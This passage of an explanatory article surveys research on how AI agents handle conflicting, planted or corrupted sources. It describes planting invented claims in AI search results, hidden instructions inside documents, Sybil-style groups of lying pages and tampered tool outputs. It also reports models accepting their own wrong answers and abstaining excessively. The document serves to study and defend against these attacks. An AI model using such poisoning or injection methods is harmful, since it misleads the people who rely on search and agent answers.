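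### Planted claims in real AI search

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a test of this on real services. The researchers invented ten harmless subjects and published three posts about each, one on YouTube, one on the Chinese portal Sohu and one on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The posts contained distinctive made-up details that the researchers could recognize in an answer. They then asked ten AI search services three questions per subject, once a day for a week, which gave 210 responses per subject. These are the results for three of the subjects:

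| Invented subject | Responses citing a planted post | Responses with the planted details | Services that cited a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 of 10 |

The posts on one other subject had no effect, apparently because the services misread its name or rewrote it into something else.

The experiment's conditions favored the posts. The researchers used the three sites that had worked best in an earlier experiment, and no honest page could contradict a post about a shop that doesn't exist. The results show how easily a claim can be accepted when no other source covers the subject, but not how often a few posts could outweigh accurate sources on a well-covered subject.

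Deceivers have a harder time with political falsehoods, because accurate reporting often exists. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes a test in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, gave ten chatbots 57 prompts. The chatbots spread Russian false narratives 32% of the time, often citing fake local news sites that belonged to one man. Those chatbots are now out of date, but the problem persists. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported in July that chatbots had cited material from a publisher under European sanctions.

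### Rewarding informative agreement

A defense can try to make lying unprofitable. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose a method called Truthful Text Summarization, which includes a page in an AI-written summary only if its claims agree with other pages' claims in an informative way. It works as follows:

1. Split the pages at random into two groups. Draft a summary of each group and break it into separate claims.
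2. Judge each page on the claims from the other group, so that no page can influence the questions it has to answer.
3. Have a language model record whether each page supports each claim, contradicts it or is silent.
4. Score the pages, drop those below a threshold, and write the final summary from the rest.

The score comes from peer prediction, a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check them. For two pages, it is:

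score = how often they take the same stance on the same claim − how often their stances match on two different claims, picked at random

A page's final score is the average of its scores with each of the other pages. Subtracting the second term, which is how often two pages' stances on different claims match, removes agreement unrelated to the facts. Two pages that contradict every claim always match, both on the same claim and on different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0.

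Now take two careful pages that each support 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, where half of the claims are true. They take the same stance on 82% of claims, and their stances on different claims match 50% of the time, so they score 0.32. In general, the expected score is:

expected score = 2π(1 − π) × α1 × α2 × η1 × η2

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and α is the share of claims that a page supports or disputes. A page's informativeness, η, is the probability that it supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. For the careful pages, η is 0.8.

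Jiang and colleagues prove that as the number of claims grows without limit, researching the facts and reporting them honestly pays a publisher at least as well as any other strategy. It pays strictly better than any strategy that ignores the facts. The theorem assumes that inclusion in the summary is worth more to the publisher than the research costs, and it has four other main conditions:

- The claims are independent of one another and equally likely to be true.
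- Given whether a claim is true, the pages' stances on it are independent.
- On average, the other pages are informative in the right direction, supporting true claims more often than false ones.
- The threshold is above zero but below the score that an honest page can expect.

The condition about the other pages assumes that no Sybil attack has succeeded. If liars reverse every stance of a careful page, their η is −0.8. Two liars then score −0.8 × −0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 with each other, the same as two honest pages, while a liar and an honest page score −0.32. With five such liars and two honest pages, each liar's average score with the other pages is 0.11, and each honest page's is −0.21. Agreement can't show which group is telling the truth, which is the same problem as the two square roots.

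A publisher who lies only occasionally doesn't need a majority of sources to deceive an agent. Reversing a share φ of a page's stances multiplies its expected score by 1 − 2φ, so one lie in 20 claims lowers the score by 10%. A stronger theorem shows that honesty is strictly better than lying, but it covers only pages that misreport at least some fixed share of claims.

The researchers also calculate how many claims are needed for a guarantee. If all the other pages are as careful as the two above and a publisher reverses a quarter of its stances, it takes about 2,600 claims to guarantee that the publisher gains at most 5% of the value of being included. The bound is cautious, and fewer claims may be enough in practice, but a handful of web pages will rarely contain close to that many.

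For the main experiments, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write seven documents per question. Four were faithful paraphrases of a correct passage, one was a short correct summary, one argued for a wrong answer, and one combined the wrong answer with hidden instructions to the model. The table shows the share of final summaries that gave the right answer, on questions from Natural Questions and from ClashEval, a collection with ready-made wrong answers:

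| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize all documents | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Tell the model to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Remove claims without majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These gains are large, but five of the seven documents came from the same correct passage, so they are one source when counting origins instead of pages. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a group of documents that share a text, in a case where that group is right.

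On Natural Questions, the four faithful paraphrases scored about 0.106 on average and the deceptive document scored 0.016, with a threshold of 0.06. By the formula above, a paraphrase could reverse a fifth of its stances and its expected score would still be above the threshold. The short correct document averaged only 0.039, probably because it did not address many of the claims. An agent using this method would often discard a brief page that answers the question correctly.

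In another test, four documents contradicted every claim. A rule that scored documents by their agreement with the majority gave these four the highest scores, and only 9.5% of its summaries were right, against 74.2% for Truthful Text Summarization. But the useless documents also lowered the honest ones' scores, to about 0.031. The researchers had cut the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01 for this test, and at 0.06 the honest documents would usually have failed too. Unlike documents in a real Sybil attack, the four never supported a shared wrong answer.

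A smaller test used real web pages for 43 questions, with hidden instructions added to one inaccurate page per question. The method got 65.9% right, compared with 46.3% for a plain summary. It seems to catch hidden instructions more easily than ordinary false statements. Pages with hidden instructions scored 0.021, clearly below the rest, but the other deceptive pages averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of truthful pages at 0.049.

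### Keeping the largest consistent set of pages

Search engines rank pages, and manipulating the top results is harder than manipulating the lower ones. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses this ranking to filter what a model reads. The model first answers the question from each page separately, and the system drops pages that don't address the question. A second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked pages, so pages 1, 2 and 3 would be chosen over pages 1, 2 and 5.

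With a perfect contradiction detector, this method removes every planted page and keeps every honest one as long as fewer than half of the pages are planted. The main theorem allows for an imperfect detector but requires that at most a fifth of the pages are planted. The chance that a planted page gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

The detector's error rates also have to stay within limits. With ten pages, two of them planted, it must wrongly report contradictions in no more than about 6% of pairs of honest pages, and miss no more than about 14% of the contradictions between honest and planted pages. With 50 pages, ten of them planted, the limit for honest pairs falls to about 1%. The detector that Shen and colleagues used is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures don't measure the same errors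 as the limits do, but they give little reason to think that the conditions hold.

Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the set contains no planted pages. The answer can still be false, because honest pages can be outdated or wrong. The theorem also assumes that honest pages agree with one another. If some flight sites give the time at the gate and others the time of takeoff, the method keeps the larger group and discards accurate pages.

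The method works well in tests with one corrupted page out of ten. This table shows GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions:

| Method | No attack | Top page corrupted | Tenth page corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all pages together | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG, which takes a vote on keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

The corrupted pages in these runs contained hidden instructions, though Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

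For longer lists of results, the system repeatedly draws two pages at random, favoring higher-ranked ones, and then looks for the largest consistent set among the resulting answers. With 50 pages, accuracy held up reasonably well even when 40% of them were corrupted. But the corrupted pages were the 20 lowest-ranked, which together had less than 4% of the total weight because each page had only 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. An attacker who controlled the top seven pages would have had more than half of the total weight.

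### Making sources expensive to create

Both defenses work only if dishonest sources have a limited share of the total weight. Counting pages can't guarantee such a limit when an attacker can always add more. A rough formula shows what can:

dishonest weight = attacker's budget × weight of a new source ÷ cost of creating it

If a convincing site costs $10 and an agent gives every new site a full vote, a deceiver can buy 100 votes for $1,000. The agent can't control how much the deceiver spends, so it has to give little weight to sources that are cheap to create.

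Search rank is one signal that is hard to fake, since search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. But a high rank is hard to fake only when other pages compete for it. A new page may reach the top with almost no effort if no other page answers the question.

A long history is also hard to fake in bulk, but an attacker can buy old domains, so an agent should restart a site's record when its owner changes. On sites where anyone can post, an agent should treat each account as a separate source, because YouTube's age is no evidence that an account opened yesterday is reliable. The earlier advice to pool a page that has little data with the rest of its website therefore makes sense only if one publisher controls the whole site.

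A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key published a text and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from impersonating an airline, for example. But anyone can generate keys for free, so signatures don't limit how many sources an attacker can invent unless a trusted party has tied each key to a real organization.

Accountable publishers can lose customers, a license or a lawsuit if a lie comes to light. This is the main protection against a source that builds up trust in order to abuse it, but it works only while the publisher would lose more than it gains from the lie. A state propaganda outlet may lose nothing, because its owner pays it to deceive readers. Making identities expensive therefore limits how many sources an attacker can create, but doesn't make those sources honest. It does make a known deceiver easier to exclude. An agent that traced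 a claim to the publisher in Euronews' report could have found that publisher on a sanctions list, whereas a newly created local news site would not be on any list.

All these signals put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. As a compromise, an agent can give all sources without an identity that is hard to acquire one vote between them, as with the six agents that shared a base model. A hundred new sites then have no more influence than one, and an honest new site can still break a tie between established ones. The cap doesn't help when no established source covers the question, because the new sites' shared vote is then the only one.

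## Checking a claim against independent evidence

An agent may be able to test what sources say even if it can't tell which of them are honest. An *independent check* on a claim is evidence that neither the suspected source nor anything dependent on it could have influenced. If an agent doubts a departure time on a flight-tracking site, the airport's own log can serve as an independent check, but a site that copies from the tracking site can't.

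The value of a confirmation depends on how often the check would also confirm a false claim. A check that confirms 95% of a source's true claims and 10% of its false ones has a likelihood ratio of 9.5. A check that shares all of the source's errors confirms everything the source says, so its ratio is 1 and the agent learns nothing from the confirmation, however accurate the check is in general.

Gorbett and colleagues, whose formula for shared errors appeared earlier, also calculate how many of a source's errors a check exposes by disagreeing. Suppose a tool accepts 5% of false claims as true and the check accepts 10%:

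| Correlation between their errors | False claims that both accept | Tool's errors that the check exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

The average correlations given earlier were 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. A check with twice the tool's error rate can therefore be very useful if its errors are independent of the tool's, and useless if they are not.

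Complete independence is rare, even in science. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach discusses the philosopher William Wimsatt's argument that several methods are unlikely to all mislead us at once if they fail independently, because the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances of failure.

Schupbach objects that many convincing experiments don't meet this condition. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried pollen from other plants, then powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion. These experiments had so much in common that a fault in Brown's setup could have skewed all the results. They were still informative because each ruled out a particular explanation. Ground-up rock isn't alive, for example, so the motion couldn't come from a life force in the pollen.

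An agent needs evidence that doesn't have the fault it suspects in the source, even if the two have other things in common. In the insurance case, the agent suspects that 18:32 is the takeoff time. A page that lists gate and takeoff times separately would settle this, even if it is on the same tracking site.

### From repeating the call to reading the record

Repeating the same call is usually the weakest check, because it catches only errors that come and go. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results that data-analysis tools returned but left the underlying tables intact. In one task, the tool gave the best-selling store's correct revenue but named the wrong store. When only the first result was false, running the whole task again raised one model's success rate from 89% to 100%.

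They then controlled what the agents saw on the second attempt, using 24 tasks in which false results had led to wrong first answers. With correct results, the agents were right in all 48 fresh attempts and in 47 of 48 attempts at reviewing the earlier work. When the new results were also false, the agents were right in none of the 48 attempts of either kind. The tasks were simple lookups in a fixed format, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence about harder work, but the comparison shows that the accuracy of a second attempt depends almost entirely on the evidence available to the agent.

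Repeated answers from one language model have the same weakness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* collected 50 answers per question from each setup it tested. In one comparison on difficult science questions, the answers strongly agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those.

Bovens and Hartmann proved that repeating a measurement can be better than using a second instrument, but they assumed that an unreliable instrument gives random answers. Claveau (2013) assumes instead that an unreliable instrument is systematically biased, which describes faulty software better, and finds that varied evidence is then generally stronger than repeated evidence. Even in that model, making the sources slightly more independent doesn't always strengthen the support for a claim.

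Asking another model can reveal mistakes in reasoning, but not facts that are missing from the text both models read. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. Its date search fetched at most 20 documents and reported "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772 for the year searched. Jeffries wrote 30 false answers based on omissions like this one and had three models compare each answer with the tool's output. The models accepted the false answers all 90 times. When the output included the missing facts, they rejected the same answers all 90 times. Clearer output helped much less with another fault, in which a document's number could be mistaken for a scanned page's number.

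The verifiers also needed the right question. Jeffries gave them 46 false answers that agents had written themselves:

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

A model is an especially poor check on its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted 30% of other models' errors, for example, would accept 50% to 79% of its own. Starting a new conversation didn't remove the effect. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when one model graded others. The grader overrated models less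 accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Switching to a different model should therefore help, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. The reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a new session, found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

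But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on 29 of the pieces), so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. The scoring may also have favored GPT-5.4, because the program matched Korean keywords and many of the other model's reviews were in English.

A different method of calculation avoids errors specific to the original tool. It can also be easier than the original task. To check a sorted list, for example, an agent only has to confirm that the items are in order and that none are missing or added. But the method has to be able to detect the suspected error. In another task by Tao and Yin, −0.145 was the correct result for the treatment group, but the tool attributed it to the control group. Checking whether −0.145 was plausible couldn't have exposed the error. An agent that went back to the rows found the right group.

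The primary record is the original data that a claim describes. Reading it is usually the best check because it avoids errors made in copying or summarizing the data. When an agent has acted on the world, the primary record is the current state of the system it acted on, not the tool's reply. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) simulated tools that sometimes completed an action but returned an error. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. When faults were frequent, an agent that simply retried after an error duplicated an action in 72% of 25 runs and had a success rate of 64%. An agent that first read the system's state duplicated an action in 20% of runs and had a success rate of 100%.

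The primary record can be misleading too. A recent change may not show up yet, so the agent should treat some readings as inconclusive and check again later. It also has to check every expected effect, since an invoice can exist in a database without the right amount. Reading the record also won't reveal an error in the record itself. If an airline employee typed the wrong departure time into the airline's database, the agent will get that time however it accesses the database.

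### Testing intrusion detectors against raw data

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) compared language models with the statistical methods described earlier, then added an independent check. The task was to classify network connections from a 2017 laboratory dataset as benign or as one of five kinds of attack. Of the four detectors, two machine-learning classifiers were right more than 99.99% of the time, a set of simple rules 99.3%, and an anomaly detector 81.3%. The anomaly detector could report only that a connection looked normal or abnormal.

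Zhang made one, two or three detectors report the same wrong label, such as "benign" for an attack, with the high confidence they normally had when they were right. The corrupted detectors stayed the same for a whole block of connections in the persistent version and changed from one connection to the next in the sporadic version.

The language models were open ones with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They saw each detector's type, label and confidence, but not the raw data. They could choose a label or abstain, which passed the connection to a human analyst and counted as an error. These are the results for persistent corruption, with the two models used in the main tests, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

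| Method | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, answering directly | 50% to 72% | 16% to 29% | 0% to 7% |
| Language models, reasoning step by step | 69% to 88% | 32% to 35% | 2% to 13% |
| Majority vote | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by reported confidence | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| Vote weighted by measured reliability | 98% | 53% | 7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 100% | 45% | 0% |

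Any method that relies on agreement will fail when three detectors give the same wrong label. The results with one corrupted detector reflect worse on the language models, because three uncorrupted detectors remained and most of the statistical methods were almost always right.

The Dawid–Skene method couldn't identify the reliable pair when the same two detectors were always wrong together. When the corrupted pair kept changing, it was right 84% of the time, because no detector was wrong consistently enough for the method to mistake it for a reliable one.

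The models also did badly when nobody had tampered with the detectors. On 300 connections where honest detectors disagreed, the weighted vote and Dawid–Skene were right at least 99% of the time. Llama abstained on 63% and was right on the other 37%, so nearly all its failures were abstentions. Zhang estimates that such a model would send analysts about 2,400 easily settled cases a day from this network.

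The main effect of corrupting a single detector was also abstention, and the models rarely adopted its wrong label. Zhang varied the confidence attached to that label from 50% to 99%. At every level, the models adopted it at most 9% of the time, but Qwen 7B's abstention rate rose from 1% to 13%. The 14B version abstained more often than the 7B version at every level. In 94% of the cases where models abstained on corrupted evidence, their explanations mentioned conflict between the tools, even when three of the four agreed. A model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer, but these explanations fit the results. An attacker could therefore overload the analysts by corrupting one detector.

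Zhang's remedy combines the vote with evidence that the detectors can't influence:

1. Give each detector one vote and ignore its stated confidence. Measure conflict as 1 minus the largest share of detectors whose reports fit the same label.
2. Compare the connection's raw data with up to 20,000 known examples of each label.
3. Accept the winning label if the conflict is at most 0.25 and the nearest known example has the same label.
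4. Otherwise, test the two leading labels against the known examples. A fixed rule takes the better-supported one, or abstains if the examples support neither. Alternatively, a language model decides after reading the test results.

The comparison with known examples uses a trust score that Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, developed for checking a classifier's predictions:

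trust score of a label = distance to the nearest example with any other label ÷ distance to the nearest example with this label

Suppose three corrupted detectors label an attack benign and the fourth identifies it correctly. The conflict is only 0.25, so "benign" would be accepted on that measure alone. But the attack is at a distance of 2 from the nearest known attack of its kind and 6 from the nearest benign connection. The attack label scores 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and "benign" scores 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, so the rule chooses the attack label despite the three-to-one majority for "benign".

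| Method | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy with the fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Remedy with a language model | 100% | 90% to 91% | 84% to 87% |
| Reliability-weighted vote with the nearest example as a fifth voter | 100% | 86% | 53% |
| Nearest example alone | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The raw-data comparison is more effective as a test of the two leading labels than as a fifth voter, because corrupted detectors can outvote a fifth voter. The test works only if the true label is one of the two, which sometimes isn't the case when three detectors are corrupted. For example, if only the anomaly detector is uncorrupted, it can report that a connection looks abnormal but not which attack it is.

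The language model adds little. It was less accurate than the fixed rule with two corrupted detectors and only slightly more accurate with three. In an earlier version of the remedy, models adopted the corrupted label in 307 cases that had reached the testing stage. The nearest-example test had supported the correct label in every one of these cases, but 88% of the models' explanations cited it as support for the wrong label. Zhang nearly eliminated these errors by replacing the scores with plain statements of which label the test supported and making the model repeat that label before answering. However, Zhang wrote the new prompt after seeing the failures and hasn't tested it on fresh data.

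That earlier version also weighted the detectors by estimated reliability, which made it worse. With two persistently corrupted detectors, the fixed rule was right 77% of the time with the weights and 100% without them. Dawid–Skene had rated the corrupted pair as almost perfectly reliable, so the system often accepted their label without a test. The true label was one of the two candidates only 60% of the time, compared with 99.5% when the detectors had equal votes. An agent can use reliability weights to choose between answers, but it shouldn't use them to decide which answers to check.

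The last row of the table shows how much the experiment favors checking. The nearest-example test was never wrong, so an agent that had it wouldn't need the detectors. The dataset makes the test easy because each attack came from a single tool and lasted between 20 minutes and 7 hours, and Zhang divided the connections at random. The known examples therefore included many from the same attack as the connection being tested.

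Zhang therefore repeated the experiment with a less reliable check, mislabeling 5% to 30% of the known examples. The nearest-example test alone was then right between 90% and 59% of the time. When at most one detector was corrupted, the remedy did about as badly as the faulty test, even when all four detectors were right, while using the test as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or higher. When two or three detectors were corrupted, the remedy again did better than the fifth-voter method. With three, the version with a language model was right between 81% and 52% of the time, compared with 27% to 7% for the fifth-voter method.

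When an independent check contradicts a group of detectors, an agent should believe whichever is less likely to be wrong. Suppose four normally excellent detectors agree, and there is a 1% chance that someone has corrupted all four. If the check is wrong 10% of the time, the odds are 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01 × 0.9, or 11 to 1, that the detectors are right. If the check is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the check is right. An agent should therefore measure a check's accuracy as it would any other source's.

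The check is also only partly independent of the detectors. It reads the raw data rather than the detectors' reports, so an attacker who tampers with those reports can't affect it. But the detectors read the same data, so an attacker who disguises the traffic itself might fool both.

### Agents that check only when told to

A check helps only if the agent runs it. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on the same 31 mathematics problems under four policies. The agents used tools for algebra and arithmetic, and a hidden program replaced at most one tool result per problem with a false one. The first policy included no check. The second, required reflection, made the agent reconsider its work after submitting an answer and then submit again. The third offered an optional review by a new copy of the same model, which saw only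 the problem and the result in question. The fourth offered an optional test by a different mathematical method, such as putting a solution back into the equation.

| Policy | Haiku 4.5, with a false result | Sonnet 5, with a false result |
|---|---|---|
| No checking policy | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Required reflection | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a new copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional test by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

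The agents asked for the optional review in only 7 of 54 problems with a false result, and for the optional test in only 19 of 55. When they used either check, the final answer was right in 25 of 26 cases. The checks might work less well if agents always used them, because an agent may ask for help mainly when an error is already easy to see.

The agents sometimes checked in other ways without being asked, such as redoing a sum. Including these checks, they checked 69% of the time when the review was available and 75% when the test was. When they didn't check under these two policies, they were right in only 12 of 31 cases.

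In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The correct answer is 104/3, but the tool returned 156/5. With no checking policy, Haiku submitted the false value. When it had to reflect, it worked out the integral by hand, noticed the difference and corrected its answer. When it could ask for a review, it submitted 156/5 without doing so. When it could run a test, it found the error by hand without using the test. The system prompt told the agents to use tools instead of doing the mathematics themselves, which may have discouraged checking by hand.

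Reflection did little harm when the tools were right. Each model flagged a correct result as wrong on one of the 31 problems, a false distrust rate of 3.2%, and still gave the right answer. But with so few problems, the true rate could easily be above 10%. The small sample also limits the main result, an improvement from reflection that is statistically significant for Haiku but not quite for Sonnet, which had made only five errors to begin with.

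The design of the test contributed a lot to the perfect scores. The models could solve most of the problems without a tool, so during reflection they could check the tool's results independently, which they couldn't do for yesterday's flight times or a long simulation. The tool also returned the true value on a second call. In 11 of the 55 runs with reflection, the agent repeated the same call and got that value, so some of the benefit came from retrying rather than checking.

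In other kinds of work, agents check without being told to. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents on command-line tasks. The agents tried to verify a finished solution 99.5% of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But the checks missed many errors, and the agents repaired only about half of those they found. Requiring these agents to check would change almost nothing. They need checks that catch more errors and a better way to fix them.

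## Choosing between answering, checking, reporting the conflict and declining

After weighing its sources, an agent might conclude that 18:32 is 80% likely to be the right departure time. Whether it should write 18:32 on the insurance form also depends on the consequences of being wrong. An 80% chance of being right is enough if the user is just curious about yesterday's flight, but perhaps too low for a claim that the insurer could reject as false.

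### The cost of a mistake sets the threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs L, declining costs c, and a right answer costs nothing. If the leading claim has probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. The agent should answer when this is less than c, which gives the rule:

answer if p > 1 − c/L

The losses can be measured in money, minutes or any other unit, because only their ratio matters. With L = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 80%, and at that point answering and declining both have an expected loss of 2. If the loss from declining is more than half the loss from a mistake, an agent with two candidate answers should always pick the more likely one, since its probability is at least 50%.

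Declining to answer is known as the reject option. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for using it in pattern recognition. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case, as it does for an agent with many users.

An error in the agent's probability estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But an agent that is 90% sure of a claim with only a 70% chance of being true will answer, with an expected loss of 3, when declining would have meant a loss of 2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities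 contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An agent could likewise set a higher threshold for the kinds of question on which it has been overconfident.

A prompt can include the same rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. Declining then scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 10 points less, so Chow's threshold is also 90%.

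Models don't necessarily adapt to such a target. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), earlier training methods that punished errors and allowed abstention produced models with a fixed level of risk tolerance. The paper describes a way to train a model to follow whatever target is in the prompt.

### When a check is worth its cost

The agent that is 80% sure, with L = 10 and c = 2, can run a check that carries a penalty of 0.5. The check picks the right one of the two candidates 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the sources' errors.

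The check will support the leader 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The leader's probability then rises to 97%, and the agent answers at an expected cost of 0.27. The other 26% of the time, the check will support the rival, whose probability rises to 69%. That is below the threshold, so the agent declines at a cost of 2. The expected total is:

0.5 + 0.74 × 0.27 + 0.26 × 2 = 1.22

Checking is therefore much better than answering or declining at once, which both cost 2. This depends on the stakes, as the table shows for the same check and the same 80%:

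| Cost of a mistake (L) | Answer now | Decline now | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | Answer |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 1.22 | Check |
| 40 | 8 | 2 | 1.82 | Check |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 2.5 | Decline |

Checking is the best choice when L is between 5 and 49. At L = 2, running the check adds more expected loss than it could remove by preventing mistakes. At L = 100, the threshold is 98%, so the agent would decline even if the check supported the leader. A check that was right 99% of the time would be worth running at L = 100, because it would reduce the expected loss to 1.11.

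A check is useful only if at least one of its possible results would change what the agent does. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in the agent's decision the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to questions an agent could ask its user. The agent considers the possible replies, estimates how much each would improve its final choice, and asks only if the average gain outweighs the burden of asking.

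The tests covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with several levels of penalty per question. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The main alternative kept asking until the model's confidence reached a fixed level, which ignores the stakes and needs retuning whenever the penalty changes. The method still relies on the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, which may be poor.

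Checks also take time, so *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives fewer points for a right answer if the model searches first. A right answer from memory scores 1 point, and a right answer after a search scores γ, which is less than 1. If γ is 0.9 and searching would make the model right 94% of the time, it should search only when its memory is less than about 85% likely to be right (0.9 × 0.94 ≈ 0.85).

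Some conflicts don't need checking. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) values a missing fact by regret, the loss the agent could incur by deciding without it. A fact that wouldn't change the decision has no value, however uncertain it is. If the insurance form asks only whether the delay exceeded three hours, and the plane was due out at 15:00, the answer is yes whether it left at 18:15 or 18:32.

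### Different ways of holding back

The calculation treats declining as one action with one cost, and researchers often group several kinds of response under "refusal" or "abstention". In the insurance case, the agent could:

- answer 18:32 and warn that the airline's database disagrees
- give both times with their sources
- ask the user which time the form requires
- fill in the rest of the form and save it without submitting it
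- stop and explain why

For an informational question, it usually works best to answer with a warning or give both values. A warning fits when one answer is clearly better supported. Giving both values is better when neither is, or when the user can judge the sources better than the agent can. Either option adds a few seconds of reading. Asking the user makes sense if the question is ambiguous, but rarely if the sources disagree about the fact the user wanted to know.

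An agent has fewer options when it has to act than when it only has to answer. If it is submitting a form that takes one departure time, it can't enter both conflicting times, and a warning after submission may come too late. The agent should do everything that doesn't depend on the disputed time, postpone the submission, and ask. Stopping altogether makes sense only if the earlier steps are also risky or would be useless without the disputed fact.

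The smaller the penalty for not giving a plain answer, the more confident an agent should be before giving one. In the example, if stopping carries a penalty of 2, the agent should answer when it is more than 80% confident. If it could list both values and the user could settle the matter from that list, at a penalty of 0.3, it should give a plain answer only when it is more than 97% confident.

### Paired tasks for acting and holding back

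In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on whether they hold back when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as managing files and booking travel. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but not the other, because a single change to the instruction, the data or the tools makes completing it wrong. Language models generated and screened the tasks, and each human reviewer rated more than 92% of a sample as well designed.

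The pairs cover eight reasons to hold back, including missing details, failed tools and conflicting evidence. Thirty pairs cover conflicting evidence, where tool results contradict each other or something in the user's request. For example, a user might mention a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm. In the version the agent should complete, the evidence is consistent.

Liu and colleagues define the right response to conflicting evidence as pointing out the conflict and asking the user to resolve it. For an informational task, clearly reporting the conflict is enough. For a task that involves an action, the agent must also avoid the disputed step, though it can still finish the safe parts. Stopping without an explanation counts as a failure. A program checks the log for forbidden actions, and a language model judges the agent's final message.

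An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always refuses scores zero. The table shows selected models, with averages over the eight categories in the first three columns of figures:

| Model | Completed the task when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both | Passed both, conflicting evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | 36.7% |
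| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 16.9% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% | 28% |

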